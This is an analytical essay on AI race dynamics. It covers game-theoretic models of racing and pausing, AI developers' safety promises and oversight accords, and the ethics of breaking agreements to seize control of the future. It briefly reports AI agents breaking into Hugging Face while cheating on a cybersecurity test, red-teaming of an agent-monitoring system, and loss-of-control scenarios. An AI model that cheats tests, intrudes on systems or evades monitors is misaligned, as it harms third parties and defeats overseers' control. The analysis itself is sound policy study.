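Higher enmity always increases the risk. Adding teams usually does too, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, for instance, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because at least one of the five is likely to be strong enough to win safely.

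Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability, since a team that knows it is nearly level with a rival has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. This makes agreements harder to design, because inspectors who check whether a rival is complying may also learn how far it has progressed. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

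Enmity depends partly on what the winner would leave for the losers. For an actor with logarithmic value in Forethought's example, winning 10,000 units is worth 4 and being left with 1 unit is worth 0, the same as a disaster. If it expects a victorious rival to leave it 1 unit, its enmity is 1. If it expects 100 units, the rival's success is worth half as much as its own, and its enmity falls to 0.5. With two fully informed teams, this would cut the risk of disaster from 42% to 23%, and the winner would give up 1% of the prize. For an actor with linear value, the same 100 units would lower enmity only to 0.99.

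Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that safety and capability are opposed. Customers may prefer a reliable product, and many researchers care about safety for its own sake. If so, a company gains less by skimping on safety than the model implies. This seems right for faults that customers notice, but it is less reassuring about a flaw that appears only once a system is powerful enough to escape control, because customers will not have had a chance to complain about it earlier.

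The formula Δ/e also bears on an argument for racing. According to Rendall and colleagues, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could use part of it for safety. In the model, a large lead makes the leader safer. But the United States would first have to gain that lead without provoking an attack, and then choose to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

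### When restraint is the better choice

Katzke and Futerman argue that, for superintelligence, defection is usually worth less than cooperation, even to an actor that is sure of getting away with it. A state that raced ahead could provoke a war, lose control of its AI, or lose its own political system to the few people who ran the project. They conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to defect if the other defects. In the earlier notation, R is greater than T, which reverses the earlier assumption, while P is still greater than S.

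They illustrate this with a payoff of 10 for each side if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. When only one defects, their table gives the cooperator 2 and the defector 0. This is probably a slip, since cooperating would then be best whatever the other side did. Swapping the 2 and the 0 makes the table fit their description.

A state in a trust dilemma should cooperate if the probability that its rival will cooperate is greater than

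(P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the corrected numbers, this is 1/(8 + 1), or about 11%, so a state could think its rival would probably cheat and still do best by complying. This supports their claim that inspections can be far from perfect. But the result depends heavily on how bad it is to win alone. If T were 9.9 instead of 2, each side would need to be 91% confident that the other would comply.

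By the earlier thresholds, if a state with logarithmic value is certain to win the race, R is greater than T only when the race carries more than a 7.5% risk of ruin. If war, loss of control and a coup at home were independent risks of 3% each, the combined risk would be about 8.7%, which is enough. A state with linear value would need a combined risk above 50%, or about 21% for each of the three. So a government that wants to keep its country safe and prosperous could easily be in a trust dilemma, while one determined to fill the galaxies with its own ideal would be in a prisoner's dilemma when facing the same technology.

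Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want security, because people who argue for racing usually say it is necessary for defence. Their argument is a fair reply to those people, but it does not address an actor that wants the accessible universe for its own sake, which is the kind of actor at issue here.

Even a state that only wants security may race out of fear. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10% chance that developing superintelligence will end in loss of control. They think it would be just as bad if China developed it, and they see a 20% chance that China will do so if the United States does not. They go ahead because 10% is less than 20%. They would hold back if inspections convinced them that the chance of China developing it was below 10%.

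### How bad loss of control would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when two self-interested states would accept a moratorium. Each state can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause until its system is completely safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C to each state. If W and C are both 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, halfway between a safe win and a catastrophe.

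Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by a factor b. Let L be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, the state should pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − 1/b)L − 1.

If the rival races, the state should pause only when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(b − 1)L − 1.

In one of their cases, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and b is about 4.48. The next table shows the results when the states are evenly matched and when one has an 88% chance of winning.

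| Outcome | Evenly matched | Leader has an 88% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

The same two states can therefore be in a trust dilemma or locked into a race, depending on how much they fear catastrophe. A pause is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage. It is also easier when states doubt that anyone can build superintelligence, because racing then does less to improve a state's odds of winning.

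In this model, the follower has more reason than the leader to break the agreement to pause. If the leader pauses, racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, while the leader can pause and still expect to win. The leader wanted to abandon the equal split, however, because it loses little by pausing but a great deal by sharing. The opposite is true of the follower. An agreement that included both a pause and a share for the loser would give each side something to lose by breaking it.

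A pause alone also does little to deter an actor with diminishing returns from defecting. When both states pause in the model, one of them still wins safely and takes the whole prize, so each faces an all-or-nothing gamble with no guaranteed share to lose. The actor with logarithmic utility in the earlier table refused to defect because it had 5,000 guaranteed units to lose.

If an altruistic developer has linear value and counts a catastrophe as 0, it values a rival's victory at v, the earlier measure of how well the rival would use the galaxies. Then C is 0 and W is 1 − v. With even odds, the developer would keep to a mutual pause if v was above about 0.61, and it would pause even while the rival raced if v was 0.9. If it thought the rival's future would be worthless (v = 0), it would break the agreement.

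Roussel and colleagues think that states are coming to see C as larger. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. These show more concern among researchers, voters and some officials, but a government can set up an institute and still want to win. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds much more like a belief that W is close to 1. The moratorium paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

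The 15% risk is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, and the boost to speed shrank in line with it, evenly matched states would race unless C was above about 2.9. The model also has only two states, which choose once, and the race ends when one of them succeeds. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain.

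Beliefs about the rival matter most in a trust dilemma. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and that people in the United States, many of them in the technology industry, have done most to spread the idea that it is. They note that the United States has loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. If both governments would prefer restraint, talk of a race could push them into one that neither wanted. In a prisoner's dilemma the talk would make no difference, because both would defect anyway.

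### Companies under law and states without it

Young puts private laboratories and states in the same game, but companies, unlike states, can usually be forced to keep their word. A court can enforce a contract, and a regulator can inspect a laboratory, fine it or close it. In the first example, T was 5 and R was 3, so a fine of more than 2 would remove the temptation to defect, even in a single round, if it were sure to be imposed. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes stop companies from competing to cut safety, but that this is much harder between sovereign states.

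Losing is also less frightening for a company than for a government, which might lose its country. The company's owners may lose a fortune, but they can buy shares in the winner, and their engineers can work there. Companies should therefore be less hostile to each other than enemy states are, unless their founders hate each other or expect the winner to rule everyone. A company close to bankruptcy may still take enormous risks, because it does not expect to survive long enough to be punished.

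The law deters a company only as long as the government is stronger. A company that expected to overpower its government would expect prison and fines only if it failed. Its threshold for defection would depend on its chance of success, as a state's does. Harsh penalties would raise the threshold but could not deter a company that was certain to win.

Governments also have reasons not to enforce the rules. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, argue that regulation would make the United States lose ground to its competitors. Competition between states can therefore free companies from rules. A leader may also care less about the future than the country does. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face an election every four years. A president about to leave office might break an agreement for a quick success and leave a successor to deal with the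 retaliation.

States can retaliate in ways that companies cannot, and the fear of nuclear war may deter a government from breaking an agreement that no court could enforce. But a treaty between states would also have to cover the companies that build the AI, and each government would have to police its own companies. The government with the leading company would have the most to gain by letting it cheat.

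## What AI developers have promised and done

In 2017, OpenAI's founders argued about whether one of them could use AI to become a dictator. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory with 55 employees. Its leaders had realised that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power to build AGI. That summer they agreed with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was funding the laboratory, that it should become a for-profit company, but they could not agree on who would control it.

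### The 2017 emails

According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and absolute control. But in an email of 13 September 2017, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and described a board that might grow to sixteen people, of whom he would appoint four.

A week later two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, sent Musk and Sam Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" and warned against "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had said he did not want that kind of control, but they feared that he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary" as the company got closer to AGI. This is the commitment problem, which could have arisen even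 if Musk meant what he said.

Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, saying that the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. Musk answered nine minutes later that discussions were over, and that they should either go off on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

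OpenAI chose which of these emails to publish, and it published them while Musk was suing it. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the same passage about absolute control, so the wording seems reliable. A fuller set of messages might still give a different impression of what Musk wanted.

OpenAI says that during the negotiations Musk told his co-founders on a call that he did not care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. If so, he had an aim beyond the Earth, but it called for a fixed sum and did not require control of the 20 billion galaxies in the accessible universe.

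Sutskever, another founder, also wanted a big lead. In July 2017 he had listed what OpenAI needed, including to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and hoped that it could set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born". In the September email, he and Brockman admitted that they had not challenged Musk's control earlier because they were thinking about financial returns two or three years away. They had nearly accepted terms that they thought could lead to a dictatorship, both for money and to keep a valuable partner.

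Musk's lawsuit went to trial in 2026, and he lost because he had brought his claims too late. The outcome did not settle whether OpenAI had wronged him. The case also shows a problem with relying on courts to enforce promises about AGI. A founder or donor has to sue within a few years of the breach, but it may take much longer to find out what a developer will do with AGI.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

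OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

OpenAI alone decides whether a rival has the right values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to building AGI for the clause to apply. If two developers were nearly level, each could deny that the other would build AGI first, and then neither would have to stop competing. No outsider has an obvious way to enforce the clause, so if OpenAI broke it, the company would mainly lose its reputation, along with any employees who had joined because of the clause.

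If OpenAI did step aside, the remaining project would have less reason to skimp on safety, as in the race models of the previous section. It would also have one fewer rival able to resist it, which would add to the concentration of power that Altman feared. The clause is therefore a good idea only if OpenAI can trust the leader with a very large lead, and OpenAI's own founders had not trusted one another that much.

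In 2018 OpenAI also gave up less by promising to help the winner than it would now, because it had less chance of winning. In December of that year Musk put the chance that OpenAI would be relevant compared with Google at 0%, unless it dramatically changed its execution and resources. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the promise to step aside, and that OpenAI acknowledged being "a much larger force in the world" than before. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* notes that the new principles emphasize the economic benefits of AI much more.

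OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026. It has not formally withdrawn the promise or announced that any rival qualifies for help, so outsiders can't tell whether it would keep the promise.

### The cap on profits

In 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, set up a company under its control that could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so an investor of $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI explained that it did not want an incentive to "capture value without bound" and so risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

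The cap on investors' returns was an attempt to give them the bounded value function from the earlier examples. An investor who has reached the cap earns nothing from further success, so has no financial reason to take more risks for it. Below the cap, investors still gain from every extra dollar of profit. The cap also did not apply to the nonprofit. If OpenAI had won control of the accessible universe, its investors would have received a tiny part and the nonprofit's board would have decided what to do with the rest. The board was supposed to use it for humanity's benefit, but that would still have given a few people enormous power.

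OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns when it restructured in 2025, and its investors now hold ordinary shares. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. OpenAI's need for capital is enough to explain why it dropped the cap. It had been saying since 2017 that it needed billions, and investors prefer unlimited returns to limited ones.

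The nonprofit kept some power. State attorneys general, the officials who oversee charities, secured commitments from OpenAI about safety and security. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) calls this the "narrow domain" in which the nonprofit kept total control. It argues that the nonprofit should answer for an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. These commitments may be harder to abandon than the Charter clause, because OpenAI made them to public officials who can investigate it. However, they cover how OpenAI handles dangerous systems and would not require it to share the profits of a successful one.

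### Anthropic's conditional pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must introduce as its models become more capable. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in the version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it dropped this promise for cases in which it has no significant lead over a competitor.

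A reasonable argument for the change is that a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But Anthropic's condition requires a developer to pause only when it has a significant lead, which is when it has the least to lose by pausing. If two developers adopt this rule and are level with each other, neither has to pause, even if both think their safeguards are inadequate and would prefer to stop together. A promise to pause if the other side also pauses would let them stop, provided that each could check on the other.

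Anthropic also judges its own lead. It changed the policy openly, so it did not secretly break a promise, but anyone who had counted on it to pause in a close race lost that protection.

### Calls to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had come to this view partly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

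The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether it followed its own safety practices. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

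Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman agreed on the need to pace AI development and promised that OpenAI would adopt the same kind of evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding capabilities back might reduce misuse by customers, but it would not stop a developer getting far ahead. It could make a secret lead more likely, since rivals often learn what is possible from each other's products.

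Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump also rejected a joint slowdown, and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The newspaper had some grounds for this, because Amodei wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China to keep it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown.

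The political scientist Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not be left to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A leader can gain from rules that keep everyone in their current positions, and in the moratorium model of the previous section, it also loses less by pausing than the follower does. Amodei may be sincere, but a self-interested leader would be expected to make the same proposal, so we can infer little about his motives from it.

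### The White House accord

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of the system.

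The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company can choose its own auditor and testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

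The monitoring covers whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, whether it breaks into other systems, and whether it is aligned. These checks mostly address misuse by customers and loss of control. A perfectly obedient AI system could pass all of them while its owner used it to take over a government. The board committee might notice and object, but the accord does not commit anyone to share power or profits with the losers.

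### What the companies had carried out by December

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic would pay Accenture for the work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

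Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, looks much stronger. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six METR researchers received work laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports. It can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data, but METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. These rights could make it embarrassing for Anthropic to hide a broken promise.

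In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, violating policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them told the press they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would matter even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, because evaluators learn a great deal from employees who are willing to talk.

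On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access fell well short of what Altman had promised. The engagements are short, from six weeks for Transluce to four months for Apollo Research. The evaluators cannot read employees' conversations on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can interview. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but in the first phase it will study only OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal.

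Apollo Research may publish unfavourable findings, and OpenAI can't demand changes just because it dislikes them. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI presents the agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Those commitments were much weaker than Altman's pledge. The agreements are pilots, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, so OpenAI could still do what Altman promised.

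Even limited access can reveal real problems. METR (2026) lists an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply much beyond the specific settings tested.

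The government began to follow up on the accord in October, when Trump's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company is to hire its outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January. None of this makes the accord legally binding, but the fixed dates will make it easier to see who has failed to act.

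| Promise | What it commits the developer to | Who can check | Cost of breaking it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Charter clause | Helping a careful rival that is close to AGI | OpenAI decides when it applies | Reputation, perhaps some staff |
| OpenAI's commitments to attorneys general | Nonprofit control over safety and security | The attorneys general | Investigation, possibly legal action |
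| Anthropic's scaling policy | Pausing without adequate safeguards, but only if well ahead | Mainly Anthropic, with some outside review | Reputation, perhaps some staff |
| Anthropic's evaluator pledge | Employee-level access | METR | METR can report it publicly |
| OpenAI's evaluator pledge | Employee-like access | Four organisations, on agreed topics | Public criticism |
| White House accord | Four layers of internal and external oversight | An auditor that each company chooses | No legal penalty |

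AI developers compete for a small number of researchers, so a damaged reputation can make it harder for them to recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and that those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. This gives developers a selfish reason to behave well, but that reason would become much weaker if AI took over most of the research and developers no longer needed to recruit people.

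### What the record shows about motives

Developers have tended to weaken their promises as keeping them meant giving up more. OpenAI removed its profit cap when it wanted more capital, left the promise to step aside out of its principles after it had become a leader, and offered evaluators less than Altman had pledged. In a close race, Anthropic made pausing depend on its lead. The main counterexample is Anthropic's agreement with METR, which gives outsiders real power to embarrass it. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term, but says that at other times it does not.

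One would expect all of this from companies that need investors, customers and staff. A share of a $30 trillion market is a strong enough reason to race, even for leaders with no interest in other galaxies. Leaders who wanted to control the far future would probably behave much the same for now, because they would need the same money and chips.

The record should therefore barely change anyone's opinion about whether such leaders exist. Suppose somebody starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the head of a particular company wants to control the far future. Suppose also that a person with this ambition would weaken an expensive promise 90% of the time, and one who only wanted the company to succeed would do so 80% of the time. After seeing the company weaken a promise, the observer should raise the 5% to

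(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 5.6%.

Better evidence would be a developer sacrificing profit for control, such as by refusing to sell a very profitable system while secretly using it to build up power. Musk's demands in 2017 come closest, because by OpenAI's account he insisted on control while saying he did not care about the equity. But many founders insist on controlling companies that make ordinary products, and Musk left when his demands were not met.

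The record also does not show how a developer would behave after winning. None of these companies has had a decisive strategic advantage, so none has had the chance to break its promises without fear of its rivals, its staff or the government. A company that raced only for market share could still end up with that chance, and its leaders might then start to want things they had never seriously considered.

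## Whether the stakes could justify breaking an agreement

Suppose the head of a leading AI developer sincerely wants the best possible future for everyone, and could gain control of the future by breaking an agreement with rivals. The size of the stakes might justify breaking the agreement, though good intentions alone would not.

### The case from expected value

Risky acts can be compared by their *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), applies this to dangers that could end intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 lives of normal length are still to come, not counting lives in space or digital minds. Cutting the chance of losing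 them by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million.

Now let N be the number of future lives at stake, p₀ the chance of securing them if a developer keeps its agreement, and p₁ the chance if it doesn't. Let B be the harm done by breaking the agreement, also measured in lives. Breaking it has the higher expected value if

(p₁ − p₀)N > B.

If N is 10^16, improving the odds by one in a million is worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. It is hard to see how breaking any promise could be as bad as losing that many lives.

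The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up without limit, and that a life is worth the same no matter when someone lives it or whether that person already exists. Bostrom offered the goal of avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb and said that there are clearly other moral ends. He did not use the calculation to excuse broken promises.

A large N is also not evidence that p₁ is greater than p₀. It makes it more important to decide correctly, whichever choice is correct. If breaking the agreement makes a good future less likely by one in a million, the expected loss is ten billion lives.

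A takeover could also make the future safer and worse at the same time. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) separates the two effects. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if the world avoids one, with 1 for acting and 0 for not acting. The gain from acting is

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

In one example, governments can form a world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero. But it would be somewhat authoritarian, and would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. If the future's value, K₀, is set at 1, the gain is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, so forming the world government is a mistake. It would still be a mistake if the future were a trillion times larger, because both terms would be multiplied by a trillion.

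The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the astronomical figures. According to Harris's *Summary* of his paper "High risk, low reward", he finds that the case for reducing existential risk is weaker when the risk is higher. If the chance of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 more centuries. Removing only this century's risk raises that to five. To gain a billion years, a takeover would have to remove the danger permanently. A ruler with enough power to do that could probably also make his own mistakes permanent.

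### When a worse actor is about to win

The case for defection is most persuasive when someone much worse is about to win. Suppose developer A has agreed with several others to limit how fast it trains new systems. A then learns that C, a dictatorship that never signed, has an 80% chance of winning a decisive strategic advantage if the others keep to the limits. Let the future that A and its partners would share be worth 1, and a future under C be worth 0.1. If A keeps the agreement, the expected value is

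0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28.

If A secretly breaks it, A has a 50% chance of winning and would use its victory almost as well as the partners would together, creating a future worth 0.9. There is a 30% chance that C wins anyway, and a 20% chance that the hurry ends in loss of control, which is worth nothing. The expected value is now

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.48.

A doesn't need to be ambitious to find this convincing. It might prefer that nobody had such power and still think it absurd to let a dictator have everything just to keep a promise.

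But A has to be right about C. If C's chance of winning against restrained rivals was really 50%, keeping the agreement would be worth 0.55, and A should have kept it. A should also have kept it if C's chance was 80% but its future would be worth 0.6, since keeping the agreement would then be worth 0.68 and breaking it 0.63.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice in 1939. He realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). He told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the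 chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. In the example, A could be similarly wrong about its own side when it values its own victory at 0.9.

C's leaders may also believe that A is the worse actor. If both accept the argument, both will race, and at least one will do so because of a false belief about the other.

### Rights and promises

Many people think some acts are wrong however much good they do. On this view, regardless of how many stars are within reach, A's partners have a right to expect A to keep its word, and the people A would rule have a right not to be ruled without their consent.

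An absolute ban on breaking promises is hard to accept if breaking one is the only way to save everyone's life. *Threshold deontology* is a compromise, in which rights and promises bind people until the harm from respecting them passes some limit. But if 10^16 possible lives count towards the limit, a tiny improvement in their chances will pass it, and a leader who thinks about the long term could then justify overriding anyone's rights.

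A defender of rights can reply that only some losses should count. Saving people who are already alive might justify breaking a promise, while creating more happy people might not, because a person who never exists has no complaint. On this view, A could still break its agreement to stop a dictatorship from killing or enslaving people now alive, but the 20 billion galaxies would add nothing to its justification.

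Agreements about AI also differ from most promises because developers make them expecting that somebody will later be tempted to do what they forbid. Everyone who signs already knows roughly how large the accessible universe is, so a signatory can't treat its size as an unexpected emergency. A promise to hold back unless the stakes are enormous would be worthless, because everyone already knows the stakes are enormous.

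New facts are a better excuse for breaking an agreement. If one of A's partners has been cheating, A probably owes that partner much less. In the example, though, the threat comes from C, and A would be deceiving partners who have kept their word. A could tell them what it has learned about C and ask them to suspend the limits. If they agree, A can exceed the limits without breaking a promise. A needs to defect in secret only if its partners would refuse or there is no time to ask. If they would refuse after seeing the same evidence, A should wonder whether it has misjudged that evidence.

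### Why the leader's own judgement is suspect

A leader who thinks that only results matter still has a reason to obey a rule against seizing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives one in the essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggests that humans may have evolved to start revolutions sincerely believing they are better than the current rulers, and then to be corrupted by power, because ancestors who behaved this way had more descendants. If so, feeling that taking power would be righteous is poor evidence that it would benefit anyone else.

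Suppose that a takeover by a leader in A's position would really be for the best in one case out of a hundred. Suppose also that such leaders become convinced of this in 95% of the cases where it is true and 20% of the cases where it is false. The probability that a convinced leader is right is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.6%.

Feeling certain raises the probability from 1% to less than 5%. These percentages are invented, but a leader who disputes them would have to give reasons to think that people who seek power are rarely wrong about deserving it.

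Yudkowsky therefore proposes that, for the good of the tribe, nobody should cheat to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. If the rule covered only cases where a takeover *seems* beneficial, people would answer that in their own case the benefit was real. The evolutionary story is speculative, but the rule is justified without it, because ambitious people tend to find good reasons for getting what they want. Sutskever and Brockman had a related worry in 2017, when they told Musk that he might keep control of OpenAI regardless of his intentions at the time.

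Yudkowsky still treats the rule as a means to good results. He would not apply it to a society of AI systems that made accurate estimates and were not prone to corruption. A leader might therefore hope to avoid the rule by asking an AI system whether the takeover is justified. But the leader's own company trained that system, and the leader chooses the question and can ask again if the answer is unwelcome. The answer would be better evidence if it came from a system that A's partners also trusted.

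People can also be biased against their own interests. Yudkowsky points out that minds that exaggerated the harm of helping themselves would need the opposite rule, one telling them to do what seemed selfish. A timid leader might keep an agreement out of fear and call it principle. But it seems unlikely that many such people run AI companies or governments.

### Five well-meaning actors

Honest leaders with no thirst for power could still bring about a disastrous takeover. Suppose five actors are each able to attempt one, and all five want only what is best for everyone. A takeover would in fact be bad, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

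1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When anybody can act alone, the person with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone. Buyers at auctions have a similar problem. As Armstrong explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

An actor that knows about the curse should demand stronger evidence before it acts. In one model in the 2016 paper, an initiative is as likely to be good as bad, and each actor's estimate of its value contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. If two actors are able to act, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1.

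A vote works better still. If the five actors agree to follow the majority, a bad takeover happens only if at least three of them misjudge it, which has a chance of about 0.9%. An actor that loses the vote can still think the others are wrong, as long as it does not act on that belief. Bostrom and his co-authors sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They also suggest deferring to existing laws and customs where this would lift the unilateralist's curse, which is a reason to keep an agreement that already forbids acting alone.

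These figures depend on the actors making their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same AI model for advice and always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a mistaken takeover would be 10% with or without a vote.

It also matters who votes. The three philosophers note that some people lack the means to undertake an initiative only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed them. A vote among the companies closest to superintelligence would leave out everyone who had refused to build it because they thought it too dangerous. A wider vote would correct for this and include more of the people who would have to live with the result.

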